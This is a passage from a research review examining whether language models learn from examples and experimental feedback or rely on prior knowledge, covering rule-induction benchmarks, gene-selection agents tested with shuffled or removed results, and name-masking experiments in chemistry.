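Thirty examples also contain little information about rules this weak. If a rule is right 65% of the time, its measured accuracy on 30 examples has a standard error of about 9 points. Even a perfect reader could not reliably distinguish that rule from one that is right 60% of the time. Thirty examples should therefore have a small effect in these tasks, whether or not the model uses them.

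The model applying a rule may also use its own knowledge to recognise an invented review, and so score well even with a useless rule. Liu and colleagues checked this by removing all mention of the task from the second prompt and asking only whether the text or image matched the stated pattern. The mean accuracy was 59.1 for rules written without examples and 59.3 for rules written with them, so the main result held. Both figures are about three points lower than before, which suggests that the applying model's own knowledge had raised the earlier scores.

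Results for single tasks were less stable. The best X-ray rule scored 5.2 points higher with examples, while the best rule for the image-model task scored 5.6 points lower. The check also can't remove the prior completely, because a model still needs medical knowledge to decide whether an X-ray matches a pattern such as visible airways.

A more informative baseline has the model classify the items without a rule. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a separate group, includes this baseline. It uses seven real tasks, including hotel reviews, news headlines, retweets and paper citations, and tests the rules on data from a different source or domain. The table gives average accuracies.

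| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no examples | 61.8 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| Rules from the task description alone | 62.4 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Rules from examples, input-output prompting | 66.1 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 61.6 |
| Rules from examples, HypoGeniC | 71.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 |

Rules written from the task description barely improved accuracy, and they lowered Llama's. An accuracy in the low sixties may be weak evidence that a rule is good, because the model applying the rule can reach that accuracy without it. The main results of Liu, Yu and He include no baseline without rules, so it is unclear how much their rules contributed.

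HypoGeniC's rules scored 7 to 14 points higher than rules from the description alone, which seems to contradict the claim that examples add nothing. Part of the gap comes from testing and selecting rules on labelled data, which the description-only condition lacked. But selection can't explain why Qwen gained 11 points from input-output prompting, where it read the examples once. The choice of tasks may matter, because general advice is probably less useful for predicting which of two headlines on the same story will get more clicks than for identifying what makes a comment unhealthy.

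### Rules tested as the model writes them

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system centred on testing. One agent proposes a hypothesis after seeing a summary of the data and five random examples. Another turns the hypothesis into measurable features, runs a statistical test that controls for other variables, and reports the result. The first agent then revises the hypothesis. Hypotheses that pass the test go into a bank that guides later proposals.

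In a dataset of US Congress speeches, an earlier method found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. ExperiGen found the same correlation, but the effect vanished when it controlled for the session of Congress. The majority party uses the phrase more often, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The original rule was therefore a poor explanation, even though it came from the data rather than the prior.

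Sengupta and colleagues report gains of 10 to 12% over prompting the model for answers with no examples or with three, and they take this as evidence that their method adds value beyond the model's prior knowledge. The percentages appear to be relative. When GPT-4o applies the hypotheses to five HypoBench tasks, the gains averaged across both test sets are 9.2 points over no examples and 7.1 over three. But this comparison can't show what the examples contributed to the hypotheses, because it measures the whole system, including the many labelled items it uses for testing, against a model that writes no hypotheses.

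A version of ExperiGen that describes the dataset's fields but shows no examples comes closer. Sengupta and colleagues tested it on two tasks, which they chose because they differ in how well a model can do from prior knowledge alone. A few examples had slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's direct answers on news headlines, but had raised it from 69.4 to 75.8 on deceptive hotel reviews from a new source. Without examples, ExperiGen's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 58.6 on headlines and from 85.1 to 65.3 on hotel reviews. The number of statistically significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 on headlines and from 16 to 4 on hotel reviews.

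The loss was larger where the prior was less adequate, as expected if the importance of examples depends on the task. But the size of that larger loss is doubtful, because another experiment in the same paper, with what seems to be the same combination of models, gives 71.0 instead of 85.1 for hotel reviews. That would shrink the loss from about 20 points to 6. The version without examples also did worse than GPT-4o with no hypotheses, which scored 69.4 on hotel reviews and 64.9 on headlines. Some of the apparent benefit of examples may therefore come from avoiding hypotheses that mislead the model applying them.

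### Tasks with a known rule

Nobody knows the true rule for spotting a fake review, so accuracy has to stand in for it. *HypoBench* also contains artificial tasks in which the researchers wrote the rule themselves and generated the data from it. In one, the model reads descriptions of students and has to find out who gets into a college. The main score is the hypothesis discovery rate:

HDR = (share of true features found) × (average correctness of their stated effects)

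If admission depends on four features, and a model finds three of them with correctness ratings of 1, 1 and 0.5, the rate is 0.75 × 0.83, or about 0.63.

Models that saw no data scored above 50% on the easy versions of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, where the rules were easy to guess (good grades for admission, for example). They scored below 20% on the voting and personality tasks, whose rules were harder to guess. With data and HypoGeniC, at least two of the four models reached 100% on the easy admission and shoe sales tasks, while the best scores on the other two tasks were 66.7% and 48.3%. Data helped in every case, but the models still did better when the rule matched their expectations.

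The researchers then reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in mathematics got in and those with an A did not. Every model except GPT-4o-mini still recovered the simple rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% as the rules became more complex.

This resembles label flipping, but here the examples could overcome the prior. One reason may be that the simple admission tasks have no noise, so the rule fits every example. A hotel-review rule that is right 65% of the time still fits about 10 of 30 examples after the labels are flipped, so a model can still find support for its first guess.

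*Searching for What Matters* (2026) extends the idea to large tables. It keeps the real names and ranges of variables from areas such as health and finance but generates new data from 351 invented causal mechanisms. A model can recognise the variables, but the relationships it learned in training may not hold in these tables.

### Proposals before and after 100 measurements

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, November 2026) uses the strongest recent models. Yang and Shi pre-registered most of their tests, writing down their predictions and criteria before running them. The hypotheses concern two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of training settings. A typical hypothesis is that a certain change to a network helps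 less when one of its connections is missing. The tables are complete, so Yang and Shi could check every hypothesis exactly.

In the direct condition, a model proposed ten claims from a description of the benchmark. In the other condition, it first designed 100 small experiments, read the results and then proposed ten claims. The table shows precision, the share of claims that were true. Random claims would have a precision of 0.11 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.14 on HPOBench.

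| Model | NAS-Bench-201, direct | NAS-Bench-201, after measuring | HPOBench, direct | HPOBench, after measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The direct scores show how strong the priors are. On NAS-Bench-201, measuring made all three models less accurate.

Precision rewards obvious claims, so Yang and Shi also measured how far a run's claims exceeded the expectations of other models:

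R = Σ (T − π), summed over the claims in a run

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gives the claim, adjusted to fit the known results. A true claim the panel gave a 30% chance adds 0.7, and a false one it gave a 97% chance subtracts 0.97.

The clearest evidence that the measurements mattered comes from GPT-6 Astra. Yang and Shi kept its experiments the same but either shuffled or withheld the results. On NAS-Bench-201, R was 1.40 higher with the real results than with shuffled ones and 0.89 higher than with none. On HPOBench, the differences were 1.42 and 0.85. All four differences met the pre-registered criteria.

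Shuffling the results also lowered precision substantially. The published ratios imply that GPT-6 Astra's precision on NAS-Bench-201 fell from about 0.69 with no results to 0.19 with shuffled ones, which is close to chance. On HPOBench, it fell from about 0.90 to 0.58. False data overrode a good prior here, whereas flipped labels had barely affected GPT-4o. The two studies used different models, tasks and forms of evidence, so the contrast can't be attributed to newer models alone.

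Using the results did not always improve the claims. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra's claims were more surprising but less often true with the real results than with none, which Yang and Shi do not count as an improvement. On HPOBench, measuring raised R without lowering precision, but asking for 40 claims in a single call worked equally well and used about two-thirds as many tokens.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worst with the measurements because it gave them too much weight. Each experiment on NAS-Bench-201 changed one network, while a claim is about the average effect over thousands of networks, so an exact result could still be unrepresentative. For 37% of Sonnet's claims, the experimental results contradicted the direction the model had rated more likely beforehand, and only 24% of those claims were true. When the results matched its prior expectation, 56% were true. For Opus, only 5% of claims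 involved such a conflict.

A note warning that each result came from a single network did not make Sonnet more cautious. Telling it to propose only claims that its prior knowledge also supported raised precision from 0.44 to 0.60, still well below the 0.79 it had achieved without measuring anything. Relying more on prior knowledge would have produced better hypotheses in this case.

Yang and Shi at first confirmed that measuring helped the Claude models find surprising truths, but their original score had a flaw. The panel gave only the probability that an effect would be higher under some condition. The score treated all the remaining probability, including the chance of no effect, as a prediction that it would be lower, so no true claim about a lower effect could count as surprising. Measuring had led the models to propose more "higher" claims, which accounted for most of the gain. With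 a corrected score, the gain disappeared in three of the four combinations of Claude model and benchmark and was inconclusive in the other.

Sonnet's best result came from a method that used no measurements. Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate call, was asked to keep 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. On NAS-Bench-201, this raised R by 1.77 over direct proposals and precision slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83. The gain depends on a few claims that recur across runs. Because both tables are public, the models' training data may have included descriptions of them, so some of these surprising true claims could be facts that Sonnet remembered and the panel did not.

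## Experiment-planning agents given shuffled results

Yang and Shi gave GPT-6 Astra one set of results before it wrote its claims. Laboratories often work in rounds instead, and several groups have built agents that receive the results of each round before choosing the next experiments. Such an agent may learn from the results, or it may work through candidates it would have proposed anyway. Researchers have tried to find out which by shuffling the results, and two such studies of genetic data reached opposite conclusions.

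### Choosing genes in rounds

In a CRISPR screen, biologists use a gene-editing tool to switch off (or sometimes boost) one gene per cell and measure some property, such as how much of an immune signal the cells make. A gene is a hit if altering it changes the property enough. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and often only a few hundred are hits, so it helps to test the most likely hits first.

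In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a language model. The prompt describes the screen and lists the results so far. The model writes a reflection on them, a research plan and a list of 128 genes to test next. The reflection often amounts to a hypothesis, for example that a particular signalling pathway controls production of the immune protein interferon-gamma. A program looks up the chosen genes in a screen that biologists have already completed, adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again. The score is the number of hits found after five rounds.

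With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found on average 21% more hits than the best statistical method for each dataset. Its lead was especially large in the early rounds, when the statistical methods had little data to learn from. Such a lead could come entirely from the model's prior knowledge.

### What shuffling removes

Suppose an agent tests four genes. A1 and A2 encode parts of one protein complex (a group of proteins that work together), and B1 and B2 encode parts of another.

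| Gene | True result | Shuffled result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | hit | hit |
| A2 | hit | miss |
| B1 | miss | hit |
| B2 | miss | miss |

The true results suggest that complex A matters, so a sensible agent would test another of its genes, A3. The shuffled results still contain two hits in four, but they give no reason to prefer A3 to B3. Of the six ways to assign two hits to four genes, four give each complex one hit, one reproduces the true results, and one points to complex B. Over many shuffles, each gene is a hit half the time.

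Accidental matches matter less in real batches. If 8 of 100 genes are hits, an average of fewer than one of those eight genes (0.64) is still labeled a hit after a shuffle. Shuffling doesn't change the prompt's length, instructions, list of tested genes or hit rate.

Permuted feedback is also false feedback, which can do harm. If H is the average number of hits found, then

H(true) − H(permuted) = [ H(true) − H(none) ] + [ H(none) − H(permuted) ]

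The first bracket is what an agent gains from true results, and the second is what it loses by following false ones. An agent that relies on its results should show both effects, so a gap near zero is fairly strong evidence that the results had little influence on the total. A large gap can be bigger than the gain from true results because it also includes the loss from false ones.

### Near-equal totals with true and permuted feedback

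Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran BioDiscoveryAgent with real and permuted feedback. For the permuted feedback, they shuffled the measured values as well as the hit labels. The five datasets each cover more than 18,000 genes. IL2 and IFNG measure the production of two immune proteins, and Carnevale measures whether immune cells resist inhibitory signals found in tumours. Sanchez measures changes in the protein tau in neurons, and Sanchez Down includes only decreases. Each campaign tested 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table shows the number of hits found, averaged over five runs.

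| Dataset | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | Claude, permuted | Llama-3.1-8B, true | Llama, permuted | Qwen-2-7B, true | Qwen, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
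| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 35.4 |
| Average | 30.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 36.5 | 39.1 | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three models did slightly better on average when the feedback was shuffled. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are insensitive to experimental results and choose genes using prior knowledge.

Qwen's results add little to the case, because it found no more hits than random choice with either true or false feedback. It seems to have had neither a useful prior for these screens nor the ability to learn from them. The same is true of Claude on the Sanchez dataset. The conclusion depends mostly on the other four datasets, where Claude clearly beat random choice and did about equally well with true and false results.

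The published averages have no measure of spread. If the total number of hits had a standard deviation of about 7 across runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 4.4 hits for one dataset and 2.0 for the average across five datasets. On that assumption, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three hits, but not a gain of ten.

The results were informative in at least some datasets. Gupta and colleagues also tested two statistical methods that predict each gene's effect from the results for similar genes, judging similarity by the language models' own numerical representations of the genes. With Llama's representations, one method (a Gaussian process) found 147.8 hits on IL2, while the Llama agent found 39.4. The other (linear UCB) found 72 on IFNG, compared with 44 for the agent. The advantage was less consistent than Gupta and colleagues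 suggest, since the Llama agent beat both methods on Sanchez Down. The Gaussian process also has the same five scores with Llama's representations as with Qwen's, which may be a reporting error.

They then built a hybrid in which the model names only five genes and a program tests the untested genes most similar to them. In one published run on IL2, the model's five genes for the second round were the first five on the list of hits from the first. The program found more than 50 new hits among their neighbours, many of them genes for parts of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. Copying names from a list takes no biological insight, but it helps only if the list is accurate. With permuted labels, the model would have copied misses, and the program would have tested their neighbours. A model can therefore pass on useful feedback without reasoning about it, if another part of the system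 uses that feedback to choose which genes to test.

### A larger gap in 2026

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) challenged this conclusion. All eight authors work at Owkin, which develops AI for drug discovery, so they have a commercial interest in agents that learn.

The study used the public JUMP Cell Painting dataset. To create it, biologists switched off about 8,000 genes, stained the cells with fluorescent dyes, photographed them and used software to measure thousands of visual features. Each simulated campaign tested 100 genes in each of ten rounds to find those that affect one feature, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. With ten features, eight conditions and ten runs of each combination, there were 800 campaigns.

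| Condition | Mean hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no feedback | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, true feedback | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no feedback | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, permuted feedback | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true feedback | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true feedback and hypothesis register | 31.4 |

The hypothesis register is a list of possible biological explanations, each with a confidence level and a status such as "active" or "weakened". The model rewrites the register every round.

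The abstract gives the effect of true over permuted feedback as 13.0 hits, comparing the register agent with a permuted version of the simpler agent. Wainrib and colleagues did not run a permuted version of the register agent, so the only matched comparison is for the simpler agent. It found 29.3 hits with true feedback and 18.4 with permuted feedback, a gap of 10.9. The register agent's extra 2.1 hits may not come from the register, because it also received data on how the tested genes affected other visual features.

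The equation above divides the matched gap into a gain of 8.9 hits from true feedback and a loss of 2.0 from false feedback. The loss is not statistically significant, so most of the gap appears to come from the benefit of true feedback. The gap was positive for all ten features but ranged from 3.5 to 30.6 hits, with a median of about 7. Two features account for 45% of the total.

### Help from gene names

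The agents with feedback received information about the hits' names as well as results. Genes in the same family often have similar names, such as KLK7, KLK10 and KLK11. A program took up to four letters from the start of each hit's name, counted how often each prefix appeared and added the five most common prefixes to the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to look for genes with names similar to those of the hits.

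This helped in a published run that searched for genes affecting a stain in the nucleus. KLK4 was a hit in round six. In round eight, the agent tested ten more genes with the KLK prefix and found three hits, although only about 2% of genes in the dataset were hits for this feature. In a matching run without feedback, the agent found no KLK hits. The prior alone seems unlikely to have led the agent to this family, so the run is good evidence that the results influenced its choices.

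This example is weaker evidence of biological reasoning, because Wainrib and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to following name prefixes. A short program that tests genes with the same prefix as earlier hits might achieve part of the gain, but the study does not include one for comparison. The Gaussian process is not an equivalent baseline, because it judged similarity from known interactions between proteins. Masking the gene names would also test how much the agent depends on them.

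An agent can also waste tests by following its results. In a run of the register agent on the same feature, TRIM28 was a hit in round three. The agent then tested 40 more TRIM genes over the next two rounds, and none were hits.

The permuted condition is harder to interpret because the prompt listed a p-value beside each hit or miss label, and a hit was any gene with a p-value below 0.05. Wainrib and colleagues say they permuted the labels but do not mention the p-values. If the p-values stayed with their genes, the model could have worked out the true hits but seems to have followed the false labels anyway. If the p-values moved with the labels, no true information was left. In either case, the fall in hits shows that the content of the feedback affected the agent's choices.

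### Why Sonnet 4.5 gained so little

Feedback raised Sonnet 4.5's average by only 1.7 hits according to the results table, or 0.8 according to the abstract, and neither figure is statistically significant. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a certain level of capability before it can learn from feedback.

Wainrib and colleagues also found that when Sonnet 4.5 had feedback, 45% of the genes it proposed were outside the dataset, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. These genes are real and often belonged to the families that the model was pursuing, though the researchers call them hallucinations. The model was ignoring the list of available genes in its prompt. A program replaced each unavailable gene with a random one, so nearly half of the genes tested for Sonnet 4.5 were chosen at random.

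A rough correction for random choices makes the two models look more alike. Choosing genes at random finds about 1.1 hits per 100 tests. If 45% of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests were random, they would have produced about 5 of its 21.8 hits, leaving 16.8 from the 550 genes it chose itself, a rate of 3.1%. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 also gives 3.1%. The correction favors Sonnet 4.5, because a model usually tests its best candidates first and finds fewer hits as it goes on. Still, Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn useful conclusions from the results and then failed to turn them into valid choices.

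One feature supports this explanation. On the feature where Sonnet 4.6 gained most from feedback, Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 21.1 hits to 31.4.

### Removing the hit labels

In *Biology-in-the-loop* (September 2026), Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech tested more recent models on 20 CRISPR screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. They removed the labels instead of permuting them, so the model still saw which genes it had already tested but not which were hits. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of true results without the harm of false ones.

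They measured performance with an enrichment factor:

EF = hits found / hits expected from the same number of random tests

A score of 1 is no better than random choice. The full formula counts invented gene names and unused places in a batch as wasted tests, but does not penalise a real gene that the original screen left out. Removing the labels lowered the scores of all five models that Edwards and colleagues tested with and without them.

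| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

The models did use the results, but without them they still kept between 80% and 91% of their advantage over random choice. Biologists published the 20 screens in 2022 and 2023, so the models' prior knowledge may include some of the hits, learned in training.

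The choice of screens also favours prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues kept only screens for which a strong language model could predict some of the hits from a description of the experiment. This suits a benchmark of useful agents, but it excludes the screens where an agent would have to rely most on its results.

Edwards and colleagues also trained a small neural network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens. During part of the training, they rewarded it for finding more hits than a version of itself that didn't see the results. AssayFormer scored 4.83 on its own. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose to 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone. AssayFormer also learned which genes are often hits across many screens, so not all of the improvement comes from better use of the current results. But it gained more from feedback than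 the language models did, which suggests that they left useful information unused.

### Measuring the next decision

The number of hits indirectly measures whether an agent used its results, because an agent can respond to them by choosing different genes that turn out no better. Similarly, flipping the labels on hotel reviews changed many individual predictions but lowered accuracy only slightly.

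Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, directly measured what an agent chooses next. Their agent, which runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, tunes neural networks rather than choosing genes. The networks predict how a quantity moves and spreads through space, which normally requires solving an equation. The agent picks twelve training settings, a program trains the network and reports its error, and the agent picks again, for 20 trials.

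The distance between two choices a and a′ is

d(a, a′) = (1/12) · ( Σ |aⱼ − a′ⱼ| over 8 numerical settings + Σ 1[aⱼ ≠ a′ⱼ] over 4 categorical settings )

Each numerical setting runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A categorical setting, such as the type of error to minimise, adds 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't. One categorical change alone gives a distance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent also doubles the base learning rate, which controls how fast the network changes during training, the sum rises by about 0.1 and the distance becomes about 0.092.

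Chan and Mora Jimenez took saved decisions and shuffled the error scores among the settings the agent had already tried. They then asked the agent for its next choice again and measured how far it was from the original. They did this five times at each of three points, early, middle and late, in each of 18 campaigns.

A language model may respond to any change in its prompt, so the experiment needed a control that changed the prompt's text but not its meaning. The control rewrote each score in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2. This altered more characters than permuting the scores did, but it moved the next choice no further than rerunning the same prompt. Permuting the scores moved the next choice 0.085 further than the notation change did, a difference about as large as changing one categorical setting. This difference was positive in all 18 campaigns, with a 95% interval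 from 0.073 to 0.108.

Shuffling the results mainly affected the agents' choices for a few settings. The number of steps that the network predicts ahead during training changed in 49.6% of choices after shuffling, compared with 14.4% when the prompt stayed the same. The optimiser, the method for updating the network, changed in 7.8% of choices after shuffling and 6.3% with the same prompt.

Permuting only the scores may have made the prompt contradict itself, because each trial's score no longer matched its training records. When Chan and Mora Jimenez moved the records along with the scores, the effect was still 0.080.

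Before the agent had any results, when it could rely only on its prior, its first choice typically did better than about 92% of random ones. Changing the description of the equation, but not the task itself, also changed the agent's proposals. It chose a learning rate of 0.001 in 80% of proposals when the text described one equation, in 39% when it described the other, and in 40% with no description. The agent therefore used both its prior and its results.

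Chan and Mora Jimenez generated only the next choice and did not continue the campaigns, so the experiment does not show whether responding to true scores led to better networks. The full agent beat random search in all 36 of its campaigns, but a good starting point could account for some of that advantage.

The same method would work for gene-picking agents. Researchers could replay a saved round once with true labels and once with permuted labels, then count how many genes the two resulting lists of 100 share. They would compare that count with the overlap between two lists generated from the same true labels. This would show whether the results in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gene choices, or changed them without producing more hits.

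### Agents that share the work with a statistical model

In some systems, a conventional statistical model also learns from the results, so a better final score doesn't necessarily mean that the language model used them. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) studied a system that predicts how mutations affect proteins. It obtains 96 new measurements in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 can change how the predictor works and how it selects the next measurements.

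Zeng and Luo compared an agent that received feedback every round with one that gave a single recommendation at the start. In both cases the predictor continued to learn from new data. Across 36 datasets, repeated feedback changed the predictor's success at picking out the best variants by only 0.0005 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.013). It also produced no detectable gain on the other main measure, how well the predictor ranked all the variants. They note that this does not prove the two agents equivalent. The predictor still had room to improve, since they later found settings that ranked the variants better than the defaults in 32 of the 36 datasets.

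*FGSS-BO* (2026) permuted results more selectively. The system keeps a record of hypotheses about promising experimental conditions, and the researchers permuted the results only for that record, while the component that predicts outcomes still received the true ones. On a stem-cell task, the best result was 0.0275 higher with true feedback, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0232 to 0.0850. The agent with permuted feedback progressed faster early on, though that difference was also uncertain. Six runs per condition are too few to settle whether the hypothesis record needs true results, but this kind of control could show whether the register used by Wainrib and colleagues contributed anything.

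### Why the gene studies disagree

The three gene studies are easier to compare as percentage gains over their controls.

| Study | Models | Rounds and genes | Control | Gain from true feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 × 128 | Permuted | −2% |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 × 100 | Permuted | +59% |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 × 100 | No feedback | +44% |
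| Edwards and colleagues | Five models | 10 × 100 | Labels removed | +8% to +14% |

The earlier study was probably large enough to detect the effect, although Wainrib and colleagues suggest it was too small. A gain of 59% would have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 32 extra hits per dataset, far more than the noise in an average of five runs.

Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and even Sonnet 4.5 gained little from feedback. But capability alone can't explain why Sonnet 4.6 gained 44% over no feedback in one study while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 9% in another. In the CRISPR study, Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest score but the largest percentage gain.

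Feedback can help more on some datasets than on others. In the CRISPR study, the models found between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many hits as random choice before they saw any labels. A model with such a strong prior has already found many of the easy hits, so feedback can help it less. On the Cell Painting data, Sonnet 4.6 without feedback was only 1.9 times better than random choice, and hits often came in families that the agent could follow. But this difference doesn't explain the result from Gupta and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with permuted feedback was 1.8 times better than random choice, and the statistical methods found many more hits on some of the same datasets, so it could still have improved a lot.

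The prompts may matter as much as the models. Wainrib and colleagues listed every available gene, pointed out common name prefixes among the hits and told the model to pursue related genes. BioDiscoveryAgent at first lets the model propose genes from memory, and adds a summary of the remaining genes only if the model repeatedly fails to produce a valid list. The prompt in the CRISPR study included the instruction to "use only your knowledge of biology", which could discourage the model from relying on the results. None of the three studies varied the prompt while holding the model and the data fixed.

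Gupta and colleagues stopped after five rounds, which could also have hidden an effect of feedback. In the published Cell Painting runs for the nuclear stain, the agent with feedback had found 18 hits after five rounds and the agent without it had found 17. By the tenth round, the totals were 35 and 28. These are single runs on one feature, but the average difference over all the features also grew with more rounds. The five-round limit probably matters less for IL2, where the Gaussian process found six times as many hits as random choice within five rounds.

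A direct test would run one recent model with both prompts on the five datasets from Gupta and colleagues and the ten Cell Painting features, each with true labels, permuted labels and no labels. Ten runs of each combination would make 900 campaigns. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 per campaign, so the test would cost about $1,350 at that rate. Listing 18,000 genes instead of 8,000 would raise the price.

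## Hidden names and reversed evidence

The gene-picking agents saw real gene names next to their results, so each choice combined the model's prior knowledge of the genes with the experimental evidence. Permuted feedback changes only the results, and name masking changes only the names. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same campaigns with real names, with neutral labels and with no chemistry, and concluded that language models react too strongly to new data.

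In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They edited data files so that the correct answer changed, but the agents often still gave the old answer.

### One ligand under three prompts

Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven published datasets: two proteins, two palladium-catalysed reactions, short peptides that clump together, materials for organic solar cells, and metal catalysts. A campaign had ten rounds. In each, the model chose three to ten candidates, and a program looked up their results.

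In one of the reactions, the model picks a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and one of 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and affect how it reacts). The best ligand is CgMe-PPh, an obscure one. The table shows how each prompt presents the problem and how often GPT-5.4 chose that ligand.

| Prompt | Task | Ligand label | Ligand properties | Choices of the best ligand |
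|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A named palladium reaction | CgMe-PPh | Given | 5.6% |
| Alias | A palladium reaction, described more vaguely | A label such as "ligand4" | Given | 22.3% |
| Blind | An unknown function of several components | A vehicle such as "Wagon" | Removed | 48.5% |

Random choice would give 8.3%, so with the real names GPT-5.4 did worse than chance. It chose a different ligand, X-Phos, 63.3% of the time with names and 12.3% in the blind version. X-Phos is the standard choice for this class of reaction. A Google Scholar search for X-Phos and "palladium" returns about 2,600 results, compared with 13 for CgMe-PPh.

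The famous name was only part of the problem, since hiding the names raised the share of correct choices by about 17 points and removing the chemical properties and the rest of the chemistry raised it by another 26. The property table describes X-Phos as very bulky and rich in electrons, qualities chemists usually want in such a ligand, so sensible general reasoning also led the model away from the best answer. Qwen3.5 showed a similar pattern, but the other three models did not clearly avoid the ligand.

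Masking names can also reveal that a model has memorised the answers. Akke and colleagues had planned to include a set of 192 perovskites. With real names, every model consistently proposed one of the three best perovskites in its first batch, before it had seen any results. Three random picks would include one of them about 5% of the time. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers hid the names and kept the properties, so they dropped the set from the main comparison.

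### What the prior was worth

To compare datasets, Akke and colleagues tracked the best result found so far in each round and took the area under that curve. They then rescaled it:

score = (model − random choice) / (best statistical method − random choice)

They did the same for the share of the top 2% of candidates found. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 matches the best statistical method. On average, no version of the language models reached 1.

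Giving the models full chemical information instead of the blind prompt was worth about 1.0 batch of data, or a tenth of the budget. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so the information could have helped substantially or done slight harm. The effect also varied widely between datasets. With full names, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell materials and the peptides, but on some other datasets they did worse than with the blind prompt.

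Because scores with the default and alias prompts were often similar, Akke and colleagues infer that the models reasoned from the chemical properties instead of recalling facts about particular names. That inference is weaker than it looks, because three of the seven datasets involve amino acids, and the alias prompt kept their real letters. Any description detailed enough to be useful would have identified them anyway. On those datasets, the alias prompt hid little more than the protein's name and some details about it.

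### Why a rational agent cannot predict its next update

Akke and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs, because performance alone does not show whether a model ignored the data or followed them too closely. A second model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the first model gave to each option being part of the best candidate. For 12 ligands, this gives 12 probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers also estimated beliefs from the candidates the model chose, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

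Suppose an agent gives ligand A a probability of 0.6. The next experiment can come out well, which would raise the figure to 0.8, or badly, which would lower it to 0.3. If the agent is rational, it must expect the good result with probability 0.6, because

0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6

The expected change in the agent's belief in A is zero, which statisticians call the martingale property. If the agent expected the belief to rise, it would already have reason to raise it. It can predict whether an update will be large or small, but not that the belief will rise or fall on average.

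He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They regress the change in belief on the belief before it:

Δb = β₁ · b + β₀ + error

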